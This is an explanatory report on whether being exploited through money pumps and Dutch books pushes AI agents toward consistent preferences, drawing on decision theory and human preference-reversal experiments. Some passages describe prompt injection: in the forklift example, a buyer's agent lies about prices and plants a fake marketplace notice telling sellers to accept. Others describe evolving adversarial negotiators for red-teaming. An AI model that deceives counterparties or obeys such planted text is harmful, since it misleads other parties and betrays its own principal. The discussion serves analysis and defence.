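# Exploitation of inconsistent AI agents by other agents, and whether it makes them more consistent

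## What does it mean to exploit an inconsistent agent?

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a task by repeatedly planning, acting and observing the result. Most current agents run on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, and have tools that let them browse the web, send messages or spend money. Companies have begun to give such agents commercial work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, describes agents from the firm Pactum that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits. People still negotiate for the suppliers, though the framework treats using software for this as a near-term step.

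An opponent exploits an agent when it gains by steering the agent into choices that are worse, by the agent's own goals, than others it had. Whether a loss of money counts as exploitation therefore depends on what the agent wanted. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) mentions a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. The traveller is back at the start with less money, but the airline has not exploited them, because they wanted the trip.

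Some agents can be exploited because they are inconsistent, meaning that they make choices or state probabilities that no single set of preferences and beliefs could produce. An old argument in economics says that such agents cannot last, because competition favours rational individuals and organisations, so optimal choices raise the odds of survival. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) describes this argument but rejects it as an account of people. Whether anything like it holds for AI agents depends on how often they lose money to exploitation, and on how they, their developers and their users respond.

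### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it holds A. A trader offers C in exchange for A plus $1. The agent accepts, because having C instead of A is worth more than $1 to it. The trader then offers B for C plus $1, and then A for B plus $1, and the agent accepts both times. After three swaps the agent holds A again but is $3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

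A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time, but that together leave it with what it had at the start and less money. For example, an agent might pay to trade A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The preferences behind these trades are inconsistent when taken together, because no set of prices fits all three. If A is worth more than B, and B more than C, then A must be worth more than C.

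Cyclic preferences can come from a rule that looks sensible. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a job candidate in 1955 choosing among a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate takes the higher rank when two salaries differ by $500 and the higher salary when they differ by $1,000. The candidate therefore prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. A dean who charges $20 per change of contract can collect $60 by leading the candidate through all three changes and back to the original offer. A shopping agent that buys the better-reviewed of two products unless the price gap is large has the same problem.

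This pump works only on an agent that judges each swap as if it were the last. An agent that knows all three offers are coming can foresee the outcome and stop partway. Philosophers have also designed pumps that work on agents with foresight, but they still dispute whether the threat of exploitation obliges every agent to be consistent.

Paying $3 to end up with something one already had is a dominated choice, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative whatever else happens. Dominated choices can be harder to spot than this. Tversky and Kahneman offer a pair of decisions to be made together. The first is between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the second is between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss, which can seem a reasonable pair, together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of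 losing $760. The other two options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case.

### The Dutch book

A bookmaker can exploit an agent's inconsistent probabilities in a similar way. Suppose an agent puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.6 and the chance of no rain also at 0.6. It would then consider $0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The agent buys both from the bookmaker for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent loses $0.20 whatever the weather. If the agent had put both chances at 0.4, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from it for $0.80 and collected $1.

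A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's stated probabilities, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing, and to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. If a set of betting odds breaks the axioms of probability, some combination of bets at those odds guarantees one side a loss. A second theorem shows that if the odds obey the axioms, no such combination exists (with some care about which bets count). Neither theorem implies that anyone will lose money, because the agent can decline to bet and the bookmaker has to notice the opportunity. A bookmaker who took the wrong side of the same bets would guarantee the agent a gain.

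How badly do a set of probabilities fail? Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure it by what this report will call the guaranteed profit: the most a bettor can be sure of winning per unit staked. In symbols it is

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the agent states for event $i$, and $b_i$ is the bettor's stake on that event, negative when the bettor sells the ticket. $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if it does not. The bettor picks the stakes that maximize its profit in the worst outcome. In the rain example, the bettor does best by selling half a unit of each ticket. It collects $0.60 and pays out $0.50 whether or not it rains, for a guaranteed profit of $0.10. This profit equals the distance from the agent's probabilities to the nearest consistent ones, 0.5 and 0.5.

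The guaranteed profit is zero exactly when the stated probabilities are consistent with one another. It never falls as the bettor asks about more events, and it may rise, so a short list of questions may miss an inconsistency that a longer one exposes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes several checks. The probabilities of an event and its complement should sum to one. An event that includes another should be at least as probable as the other. The same event should also get the same probability under two descriptions. An agent that fails this last check is assigning probabilities to sentences rather than events, and a bettor can profit by buying a bet on the event under the lower-priced description and selling it under the higher-priced one.

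### Four ways of losing

Consistency guarantees fairly little. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. No Dutch book exists against that forecaster, but anyone willing to bet the other way will win a fortune from them. So losing to another agent does not show that an agent was inconsistent. The loss could have at least four different causes, which call for different repairs.

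In the case described so far, the opponent exploits the agent's inconsistency. The opponent profits just by choosing which offers to make, and in what order or words, without needing to lie or keep a secret.

An agent can also lose money because of a false belief rather than inconsistent preferences. For example, an opponent may falsely claim to have finished a job, and a credulous agent pays. Paying was the right choice given what the agent believed. Gustafsson makes the general point, when setting the rules for a fair money pump, that losing to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality. Such an agent needs better information or more suspicion, because more consistent preferences would not prevent the loss.

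An agent can also lose out by bargaining weakly. Each party in a negotiation has a reservation value, the worst price at which a deal is still as good for it as walking away. If a seller's is $70 and the buyer's is $100, any price in between leaves both better off, and they are bargaining over how to divide $30. A seller that settles at $72 has gained $2, but a tougher or more patient one might have got $90. The outcome doesn't depend only on skill, because neither side can see the other's reservation value. As Hammond and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, each must weigh a better price against the risk of refusal. Even a sensible demand sometimes ends in no deal.

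An agent built on a language model reads both its owner's orders and the other side's messages as text, and it can mistake one for the other. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone exploits this by hiding instructions in a message. The attack works only on software that takes orders in ordinary language, and an agent that obeys a planted instruction has not really weighed the deal it was offered. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes prompt injection as text crafted to resemble system instructions, and distinguishes it from the psychological tactics that marketers use on people, such as stirring up fear about a competitor.

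### Telling them apart

An agent can be tested for inconsistency by holding the payoffs and the facts fixed, changing only the wording, order or context, and seeing whether its choice changes. The test relies on what Tversky and Kahneman call invariance, the principle that different descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same choice. A gullible agent that believes a false claim should still believe it when the offer is reworded, and a weak bargainer should still accept the same poor price. If the choice changes, gullibility or weak bargaining alone doesn't explain it.

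Changing the order of offers also exposes the cyclic preferences behind a money pump. Suppose the agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A starts with A and is offered a free swap for each of the other two items, once each. If C is offered first, it takes C, then trades C for B and ends with B. If B is offered first, it refuses, then takes C and ends with C. An agent with a settled ranking would end with its favourite in either order.

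The variants in the test must not contain commands to the agent, or the test will also pick up the effects of hidden instructions. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an experimenter has to repeat each variant many times and compare how often the agent makes each choice.

*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) raises a deeper objection about experiments on people. Logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information. "85% survive" and "15% die" state the same fact, but a speaker's choice between them may hint at what the speaker thinks of the treatment, and a listener who responds to that hint is not being inconsistent. Preferences may also be incomplete. Someone who values a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact figure in mind, can buy it at $14 under one description and refuse under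 another without either choice being wrong. So a changed choice is good evidence of inconsistency only if the new wording adds no relevant information and the agent's goals rank the options. The second condition is easier to meet when the options are amounts of money, since an agent told to maximise profit should rank $90 above $72 however they are described.

Real cases rarely fit a single category. Suppose an agent is selling a used forklift for a small firm that would rather keep it than take less than $5,000. In one message, a buyer's agent falsely claims that similar forklifts sold for $4,900 last week, bids $5,500 less a $300 collection charge, and adds a line, formatted like a notice from the marketplace, telling automated sellers to accept the first bid above their minimum. The selling agent accepts at once, although another buyer would have paid $6,000.

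The agent may have accepted because it believed the false prices, because it obeyed the fake notice, or because it takes any bid over $5,000 without making a counter-offer. Or the $5,500 headline may have swayed it, and it would have rejected a flat $5,200, even though the two offers pay the same. Only this last explanation involves inconsistency. Rerunning the sale with one element changed at a time can test these explanations, but the results may still be unclear, because the agent might accept only when two of the tricks are combined.

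We should expect mixtures like this from an adaptive opponent, one that searches by trial or training for whatever beats a particular agent. Reid and colleagues use the term policy exploitation for the result, in which one agent finds a flaw in the other and builds a strategy on it. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce such an opponent on purpose. A program writes many variants of the opponent's instructions, plays each against the same target, keeps the ones that earn most and repeats. Because the program selects only for profit, it keeps any profitable tactic, whether a false promise, a planted order or a clever framing, and the opponent's winnings alone do not show which of these produced them.

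### How losses could change agents

Losses matter in the long run if they change which agents, or which versions of an agent, stay in use. Selection pressure here means the tendency of losses to do this. Hammond and colleagues distinguish it from competitive pressure, which can exist even where nothing can adapt. Grace lists three ways it might favour consistency, and each has a counterpart among commercial agents.

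The agent may revise itself. In Grace's example, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for a version with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $1 a week more than it did at first, for a membership that can't be used in the daytime, even for the morning classes. If the program prefers having money to wasting it, it has a reason to change how it chooses, though it needs a way to notice the waste and act on it. Its developer may instead repair or retrain it after seeing the bill, or the user may switch to another assistant.

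All of these routes depend on someone noticing the loss. Losing $3 in return for nothing is easy to see in a transaction log, while a forklift sold at $5,200 looks like a successful sale. Selection may also improve the exploiters along with their targets. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated dealing favours strategies that extract more value, whether or not anyone approves of them.

Pressure to avoid losing money also need not make an agent more consistent. The developer of the agent in the money pump could add a rule against paying to get back something it has just given up. This is a patch, meaning a repair aimed at one known failure. A patch can be a prompt rule, a fixed check in the software or training examples of the failure. The rule blocks the third swap, but the agent still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so a trader can get around the rule by offering a near-copy of A at the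 last step.

The alternative is a uniform decision procedure, one method of choosing that an agent applies in every setting, instead of many separate habits. For example, the agent might convert every option into a dollar amount and always take the higher one. Because dollar amounts have a fixed order, its preferences could not form a cycle among any goods. Tversky and Kahneman discuss a related idea, in which the chooser first translates every version of a problem into one standard form. An agent that did this would treat a flat $5,200 and $5,500 less $300 as the same bid.

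Consolidation replaces an agent's many separate habits of choice with one consistent decision rule. A developer can keep adding patches for years without consolidating the agent, and the two look alike from the outside for a while because both stop the known tricks from working. But if an opponent tries something nobody has patched, such as a new wording of an old trick, a patched agent may fall for it, while a consolidated agent should not, though it could still believe a lie about last week's prices.

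## Does the threat of exploitation require an agent to follow one consistent rule?

The idea that exploitation leads to consolidation began as a prediction about machines far more capable than today's. Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that AI systems able to improve themselves would converge on a design rooted in John von Neumann's work on economics. A year later, in *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro added that such systems would be driven to represent their goals as a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a numerical score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, developed the argument further. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines a simple version of it, while noting that Yudkowsky's own view has more nuance:

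1. Capable agents will avoid exploitation.
2. Only agents that act as if they maximise expected utility can avoid it.
3. So capable agents will act as if they maximise expected utility.

The conclusion concerns only behaviour. An agent can act as if it maximises expected utility without calculating it, just as a dog can catch a ball without solving equations.

### The four axioms

The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is:

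$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} Cr(s)\,U(s_a)$$

Here each $s$ is a way the world might be, $Cr(s)$ is the probability the agent gives to $s$, and $U(s_a)$ is the utility of the outcome if the agent takes action $a$ in $s$. Bales compares this to the average payout of a bet on a fair coin. If the bet wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails, its average payout is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3.

An agent acts this way if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The options they cover include gambles as well as sure things.

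- Completeness: given any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that yields A or C to one that yields B or C with the same odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse than B.

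Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem of this kind in the 1940s. It concerns only the structure of preferences, not trades, opponents or losses, so it does not show that an agent that breaks an axiom will lose money.

Two other results do concern losses, but neither shows that an agent must follow one consistent rule to avoid exploitation. The Dutch book theorem covers only an agent's probabilities, and an agent with consistent probabilities can still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The complete class theorem, from statistics, comes closer, because it implies that an agent avoids dominated policies only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, which are two of the axioms that the threat of exploitation was supposed to establish.

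So the second step of the argument needs a separate money pump for each axiom. Each pump relies on assumptions about how the agent chooses, and a capable agent might not satisfy them.

### Pumps that work on an agent with foresight

Foresight defeats the three-swap money pump, but *Money-Pump Arguments* repairs it by moving the payment to the front. Suppose again that the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that it holds A. A trader announces three offers, each of which it will make only if the agent refuses the one before:

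1. Pay $1, keep A, and the trader goes away.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

The agent reasons backward from the last offer. It would accept the third offer, because it prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer therefore means getting C, and since it prefers B to C, it would accept B. This means that refusing the first offer leads to B. The agent prefers A to B by more than $1, so it pays the trader to leave. It could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson shows that a trader could collect over $1 million with a longer series of the same kind, provided that small changes in the agent's wealth don't alter its preferences.

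A similar pump works against an agent that violates independence. Suppose an agent would rather go to Paris than Rome, but would rather have a ticket that wins a trip to Rome if a coin lands heads than one that wins a trip to Paris on heads. It holds the Rome ticket. A trader says it will offer to swap Rome for Paris if the coin lands heads, unless the agent pays $1 now. The agent knows it would accept the swap, which would turn its Rome ticket into a Paris ticket. It likes that ticket less, so it pays. Again, it could have kept the Rome ticket for free by refusing to pay now and turning down the swap later.

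Continuity is harder to defend. Gustafsson's example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. This person would pay the same fixed sum to remove a risk of death whether it was one in a million or one in a billion. That may be odd, but the payment buys a lower risk of death, so it isn't a guaranteed loss. Gustafsson calls the argument "almost" a money pump. Bales thinks this alone makes the second step false as stated, though a modest repair is available. Mathematicians have models of choice that don't require continuity, and a modeller could also assume it for convenience.

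### Sticking to a plan

The agent in the first of these pumps could try to avoid exploitation by deciding at the start to refuse every offer. Philosophers call this resolute choice, which means making a plan and keeping to it even where the agent would choose differently without one. The difficulty comes at the third and final offer, when the agent holds A and the trader offers C. To keep to its plan, the agent has to refuse C even though it prefers C to A.

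Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. If the agent just overrides its preference for C, it acts irrationally at that moment. If making the plan changes its preferences so that it no longer wants C, it escapes the pump by giving up its cyclic preferences, which is what the argument concludes it should do. If the plan binds the agent so that it can't accept C, then binding itself was an extra option that the original problem didn't include, and that option might have a downside. An agent might also care about not being pumped for its own sake, but Gustafsson replies that by the time this concern would matter, the chance to keep A is a sunk cost.

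These objections concern what rationality requires, which is what Gustafsson aims to find out. They matter less for predicting what software will do. A developer could patch the agent with a check that refuses every swap once it has set a plan, and the agent would then keep A whatever it preferred at the third offer. It would miss out on C, which it would rather have had, but the trader would get nothing.

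### An agent that can't compare everything

An agent can refuse an offer much more easily if its preferences are incomplete. Bales cites the philosopher Elliott Thornley for the view that no money pump forces an advanced AI to have complete preferences. This matters for other axioms too, because the arguments for full transitivity and for the strong form of independence assume completeness, although Gustafsson's pump against cycles does not.

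An agent that books holidays might prefer neither a mountain cabin to a seaside flat nor the flat to the cabin. If it is exactly indifferent, adding $20 to either option would make it prefer that option. If it has a preferential gap, it would still have no preference after the $20 was added. Many people have such gaps when they compare careers or cities. Completeness rules out these gaps, so an agent that has them can't be maximising expected utility.

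A trader can try to use the gap. The agent holds the cabin, and the trader offers two swaps:

```
Holds the cabin
├── refuses the first swap  → cabin
└── accepts the first swap, and holds the flat
    ├── refuses the second swap → flat
    └── accepts the second swap → cabin, minus $20
```

Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, because it doesn't prefer the cabin to the flat or the flat to the cabin minus $20. But if it accepts both, it ends up with the cabin it started with and $20 less.

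The agent can avoid exploitation by following the rule of never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. It turned down the cabin when it accepted the first swap. The cabin minus $20 is worse than the cabin, so the agent refuses the second swap and keeps the flat. Unlike the cyclic agent, it doesn't have to refuse something it wanted, because it had no preference between the flat and the cabin minus $20.

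The rule never forces the agent to act against a preference, as long as the agent knows which offers are coming, can reason backwards from them, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose it turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. Because it saw this choice coming, it would have turned down A only if at least one of B and C was no worse than A. Now suppose that B is worse than A, so the rule requires the agent to take C, but that it prefers B to C. Then C is worse than B, which is worse than A, so both options are worse than A and the agent would not have turned A down.

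Gustafsson has a cleverer pump for agents with gaps in their preferences. The trader has four offers for an agent that holds the cabin: the cabin minus $10, the cabin minus $20, the flat, and the flat minus $10. It makes each offer only if the agent refuses the one before. A cautious agent reasons that it might accept the last offer, so it would be safer to take the flat at the third. At the second offer, its choice would then be between the cabin minus $20 and the flat, and it might pick either. To avoid the risk of losing $20, it accepts the first offer and pays $10 to keep the cabin it already had.

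But an agent that follows the rule won't take the second offer after refusing the first, or the fourth after refusing the third. It can see that refusing will leave it with the cabin or the flat at full value, so it has no reason to pay $10.

Gustafsson's pump works only if an agent's choices always depend only on the options still ahead. An agent following the rule breaks that assumption because it also considers the options it gave up. Gustafsson sees no reason why taking the worse cabin would be irrational once the better one is gone. That may be right, but an agent can avoid the pump by following the rule even if rationality doesn't require it to.

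The rule should apply only until the agent learns something new about how its gambles turned out. Suppose the agent gives up the cabin for a raffle ticket that is a better prospect, and the ticket loses. If someone then offers it the cabin for $20, it should be free to accept. The rule also requires the agent to remember its past choices. An agent that starts each conversation afresh won't know that it gave up the cabin yesterday, so a trader could collect the $20 by coming back the next day.

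To an observer, an agent that follows the rule will gradually appear to have complete preferences. Once it has taken the flat, it consistently refuses the cabin minus $20, and each such choice fills a gap in its apparent preferences. Bales, who is interested only in predicting behaviour, suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for that purpose, but doesn't argue the point at length. However, the preferences the agent seems to acquire depend on the order in which the offers arrived, so an observer couldn't have known them in advance.

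### A group with no single ranking

An agent can be far from maximising expected utility and still be safe from exploitation. One example is a pair of holidaymakers who jointly own a booking. Each has consistent preferences, but one loves the mountains and the other the sea. They swap the booking only if neither would be worse off and at least one would be better off.

If they hold the cabin, the mountain lover blocks a swap for the flat plus $20. If they hold the flat, the sea lover blocks a swap for the cabin plus $20. No single utility function fits both refusals. The first requires the cabin to have at least as much utility as the flat plus $20, and so more than the flat alone. The second requires the flat to have more utility than the cabin.

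Nobody can use them as a money pump, though, because every swap they agree to leaves one of them better off and neither worse off. No series of such swaps can bring them back to the same booking with less money. Similarly, a market as a whole has no ranking of outcomes, but nobody can take its money through a cycle of trades, because each trade happens only if the people making it agree.

The couple can still miss a bargain. If a trader offers them the flat for the cabin, and would then offer the cabin plus $20 for the flat, the couple will block the first swap and miss out on the $20, unless they know about the second offer and judge the two together. But no opponent profits from their loss. The couple also use the same decision procedure everywhere without maximising expected utility, so even if exploitation does lead to consolidation, it needn't lead to the rule Omohundro had in mind.

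### What defenders say

Some defenders of the original argument think this criticism is mostly about words. Every theorem has assumptions, and an informal summary leaves some of them out. They also point out that it is easy to prove a theorem linking money pumps to consistency. Let $r(x, y)$ be the most an agent would pay to swap $x$ for $y$, negative if someone would have to pay it. Suppose no round trip makes it pay more than it gets back. Then

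$$r(x,y) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ r(y,z) > 0 \ \Rightarrow \ r(z,x) < 0$$

because otherwise the trip from $x$ to $y$ to $z$ and back to $x$ would cost it money. So an agent that can't be pumped has no cycles of this kind. The proof is sound, but it takes for granted that the agent can put an exact price on every swap, and an agent with gaps can't do that.

A better reply is that the prediction never needed to be so strict. An AI might break an axiom on one trivial matter that never comes up, and although it would not strictly be maximising expected utility, nobody dealing with it could tell. On this view, the useful claim is that people won't be able to find and exploit inconsistencies in a very capable system. This is more plausible, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about gaps, because an agent that follows the rule can have large gaps on matters that come up every day and still be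 safe from these pumps.

Defenders also doubt that a capable system would leave important comparisons unsettled when it could think a little longer and decide. But it might, because comparing everything takes computing time, and a system trained to reflect human values may inherit the gaps in them. Developers might even want gaps. For example, a system trained to do nothing in unfamiliar situations would leave many options unranked.

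All these escapes work by letting the agent turn down offers, so they don't help against an opponent that can take what it wants without asking.

On balance, money pumps are a fairly good argument against cyclic preferences in an agent that keeps no plan and no memory of past offers. They are a much weaker argument against incomplete preferences, and there is no true money pump against preferences that violate continuity.

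### Would capable agents bother?

Bales also rejects the first step, that capable agents will avoid exploitation. The usual argument for this step is that developers, competition and eventually AI systems themselves will push strongly toward more competent AI, and that being exploitable is a form of incompetence.

Yet some organisations under heavy competitive pressure are exploitable in principle. Bales gives the example of a three-member company board that decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, even though each member's own preferences can be consistent. Companies still use majority votes, presumably because the danger is small or because voting has benefits that outweigh it.

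Greater intelligence may not make agents more consistent either. Bales cites research suggesting that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. This may be because a mind that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent.

The benefits of being unexploitable are also smaller than they look. A weakness does no harm until an opponent exploits it, and to do that the opponent has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right goods to trade. For example, if an agent has cyclic preferences involving a rare mineral, only an opponent who has some of that mineral can exploit them. And an opponent that can't money-pump the agent can still turn to fraud or threats, which account for most exploitation between people.

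Making an agent consistent also has drawbacks. The effort could instead go into making the agent better at judging investments, which might save it more money. Maximising expected utility exactly, over a detailed description of the world, takes more computation than any real system could manage, so the agent would have to approximate it. An AI that trains its own successor might even object to making the successor consistent. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and trains a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to swap C for A, which the original AI considers a change for the worse.

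Bales also questions whether the conclusion would be informative. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. The agent may value a banana most at noon, a carrot most at one o'clock and an apple most at two, in which case its preferences are not cyclical, even though the trades look that way. With enough freedom to choose the utilities, a modeller can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility. Knowing that an AI will maximise expected utility therefore doesn't help us predict what it will do unless we already know something about its goals.

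Bales still accepts a weaker claim, that pressure to be competent will push advanced AI closer to being unexploitable than it would otherwise have been, especially in situations that it often meets and where exploitation is a serious risk. This is compatible with a shopping agent that is consistent about prices, where inconsistency would lose it money every day, but very inconsistent about products it has never been offered.

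### How strong is the push?

Grace defends a similar claim against the objection that any behaviour fits some utility function. Grace argues that conflicting preferences give an agent, or its developer, a reason to change something, even if an observer could describe everything the agent has done so far as consistent. For example, suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from the street, but only the second is likely to drive off, once the couple agrees.

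Grace also guesses that an agent that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a figure such as twelve, and is unlikely to develop a strange new goal that happens to fit its past behaviour. If so, such changes would leave agents wanting roughly what they wanted before, but wasting less to get it.

None of this shows how strong the pressure towards consistency is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary written mainly by Grace, lists four conditions for an agent to become more consistent without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be a relation among many preferences that it can't easily inspect. The likely loss must be big enough to deserve attention. The agent must be able to change its own preferences. Finally, the prospect of loss must move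 it towards consistency, which may not happen. An agent that approved of every swap in the cycle might conclude that paying $3 for nothing was fine, because it was the sum of three good deals.

AI Impacts allows that the pressure toward consistency may be so weak as to be "often irrelevant". Grace observes that people have had hundreds of thousands of years to become consistent and still make choices that violate independence in the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of gambles. Software may be easier to change than people, though, so the comparison is limited.

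The answer then depends on who would exploit the agent, and how often. Gustafsson doesn't try to settle this, because the book's argument requires only that a money pump be possible. An AI agent in business might be exploited rarely or often. Few of the people it deals with will think of looking for a cycle in its preferences, but an adaptive opponent with its own copy of the agent could search for one in private. It is also unclear how widely exploitation would make an agent consistent. One that loses money on used cars may become consistent only about used cars. Economists have studied whether people who trade for a living become more consistent, and whether that consistency carries over to other choices.

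## Has being exploited made human traders more consistent?

Psychologists and economists have money-pumped volunteers to see whether losing money makes people more consistent. Most of these experiments use preference reversal, in which someone chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the gamble they turned down.

### How an experimenter profits from a reversal

Researchers have used one pair of bets many times. The safe bet gives a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The long shot gives an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Their average payouts are almost the same, at $3.86 and $3.85. Many people would rather play the safe bet, but set a higher minimum selling price for the long shot.

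*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reported this pattern in three experiments. In one of them, according to a review by Braga (2003), *Preference Reversal*, people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot in 42.5% of responses, and showed the opposite reversal in only 3.1%. Carelessness alone would probably have produced a more even split. Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the reversals to people pricing a bet by starting from the amount they could win and not adjusting far enough downward. Two economists, Grether and Plott, set out to discredit the finding in 1979 but reproduced it. When participants played the bets for real money, the usual reversal fell only from 29% to 26% of all choices.

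Suppose someone prefers a safe bet to a long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. The experimenter sells them the long shot for $5, swaps it for the safe bet, and buys the safe bet back for $3. The person again holds no bet, but has lost $2.

The experimenter mostly profits from people having one habit for choosing and another for pricing, rather than from a cycle in their preferences. Braga describes a 1990 test in which Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman picked a sum between a person's two prices, say $4, and asked the person to choose between that sum and each bet. Someone with cyclic preferences would take the long shot over $4, $4 over the safe bet, and the safe bet over the long shot. Only 10% of the reversals they could check this way fitted that pattern. In about two thirds, people took the $4 over either bet. Those choices were consistent with one another, but not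 with the price above $4 that they had put on the long shot.

People don't always want to give up these habits once they see the problem. Lichtenstein interviewed a student who had priced a long shot at 550 points and a safe bet at 400, but always chose the safe bet. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript, Lichtenstein talks the student through the money pump and comes out 149 points ahead. The student agrees that the answers don't fit together, but would still be happier playing the safe bet and doesn't want to price the long shot below 400 "just to make myself look rational". No real money was at stake, so the student had little reason to resolve the inconsistency.

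### What people learned from losing money

Real losses had more effect. Braga reports a 1985 experiment by Berg and colleagues, who had people choose between and price six pairs of bets, then repeat the task. In between, the experimenters pumped some of the participants once for every reversal they had made. The average number of reversals per person fell from 2.42 to 1.60 in that group, and from 1.89 to 1.68 in a group that wasn't pumped. The remaining reversals also got smaller, with the average gap between the two prices falling by 46% in the pumped group and 29% in the other. However, the pumped group started with more reversals and ended with about as many as the other group, so some of its larger improvement may have been chance.

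Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, used a much harsher design. They showed each person one pair of bets at a time and asked which bet they preferred and what a fair price for each would be. If the answers conflicted, they ran the pump for real money and asked about the same pair again, until the answers were consistent. According to Braga, 29 of the 83 participants reversed on the first pair and took an average of 1.7 rounds of pumping to stop. Five of the 29 reversed on the second pair, and none did on the third.

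This shows that people can learn very quickly to avoid being money-pumped, and that they still avoid it when the bets change. But each new pair posed the same kind of problem, with the choice and the prices next to each other. Participants could have avoided the pump by learning to put the higher price on whichever bet they had just chosen. That rule wouldn't help much outside the experiment, since people rarely have to choose between two things and price both at the same time.

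### Whether the lesson spread

Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that people who had faced this kind of discipline in one setting were also more consistent in another setting that had none. The effect held even when the second set of choices was hypothetical and the prizes were experiences of nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. This is the best evidence in these experiments that exploitation can make people more consistent beyond the setting where it happens.

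However, the lesson that spread may have been to value long shots less rather than to be consistent. Cherry and colleagues observe that people stopped reversing by lowering the values they stated, and Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, report that the main change was a lower value for the long shot. A person who has learned only that long shots are worth less than they seem will make fewer of the usual reversals in any setting. If they lower their values too far, they will start making the opposite reversal, choosing a long shot and then pricing it below the safe bet.

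A later study by Cherry and Shogren, which Loomes and colleagues also summarise, supports this reading. Money-pumping people lowered the values they put on low-probability gambles even outside the preference reversal tasks, where there was no conflicting choice to correct. People in the study who only heard made-up examples of money pumps improved in similar ways, so an explanation may have much of the effect of a real loss.

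### Markets where nobody runs a pump

Loomes and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about ordinary markets from any of this. They argue that people outside the laboratory meet an obvious money pump only in confidence tricks, and usually protect themselves with a simple rule such as ignoring unsolicited offers. They therefore tested whether trading makes people more consistent when nobody is exploiting them.

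They had 175 students trade two bets in auctions, in groups of five or seven, and repeated each auction six times. The long shot gave a 19% chance of £18, and the safe bet an 81% chance of £4. At the end, each student chose between the two bets. These are the numbers of students whose choice conflicted with their prices:

| | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Selling: chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | 49 | 42 |
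| Selling: chose long shot, priced safe bet higher | 10 | 19 |
| Buying: chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | 39 | 41 |
| Buying: chose long shot, priced safe bet higher | 10 | 12 |

The total number of reversals rose slightly in both kinds of auction. In the selling auctions, students cut their prices more for the long shot than for the safe bet. This removed some of the usual reversals but added about as many of the opposite kind.

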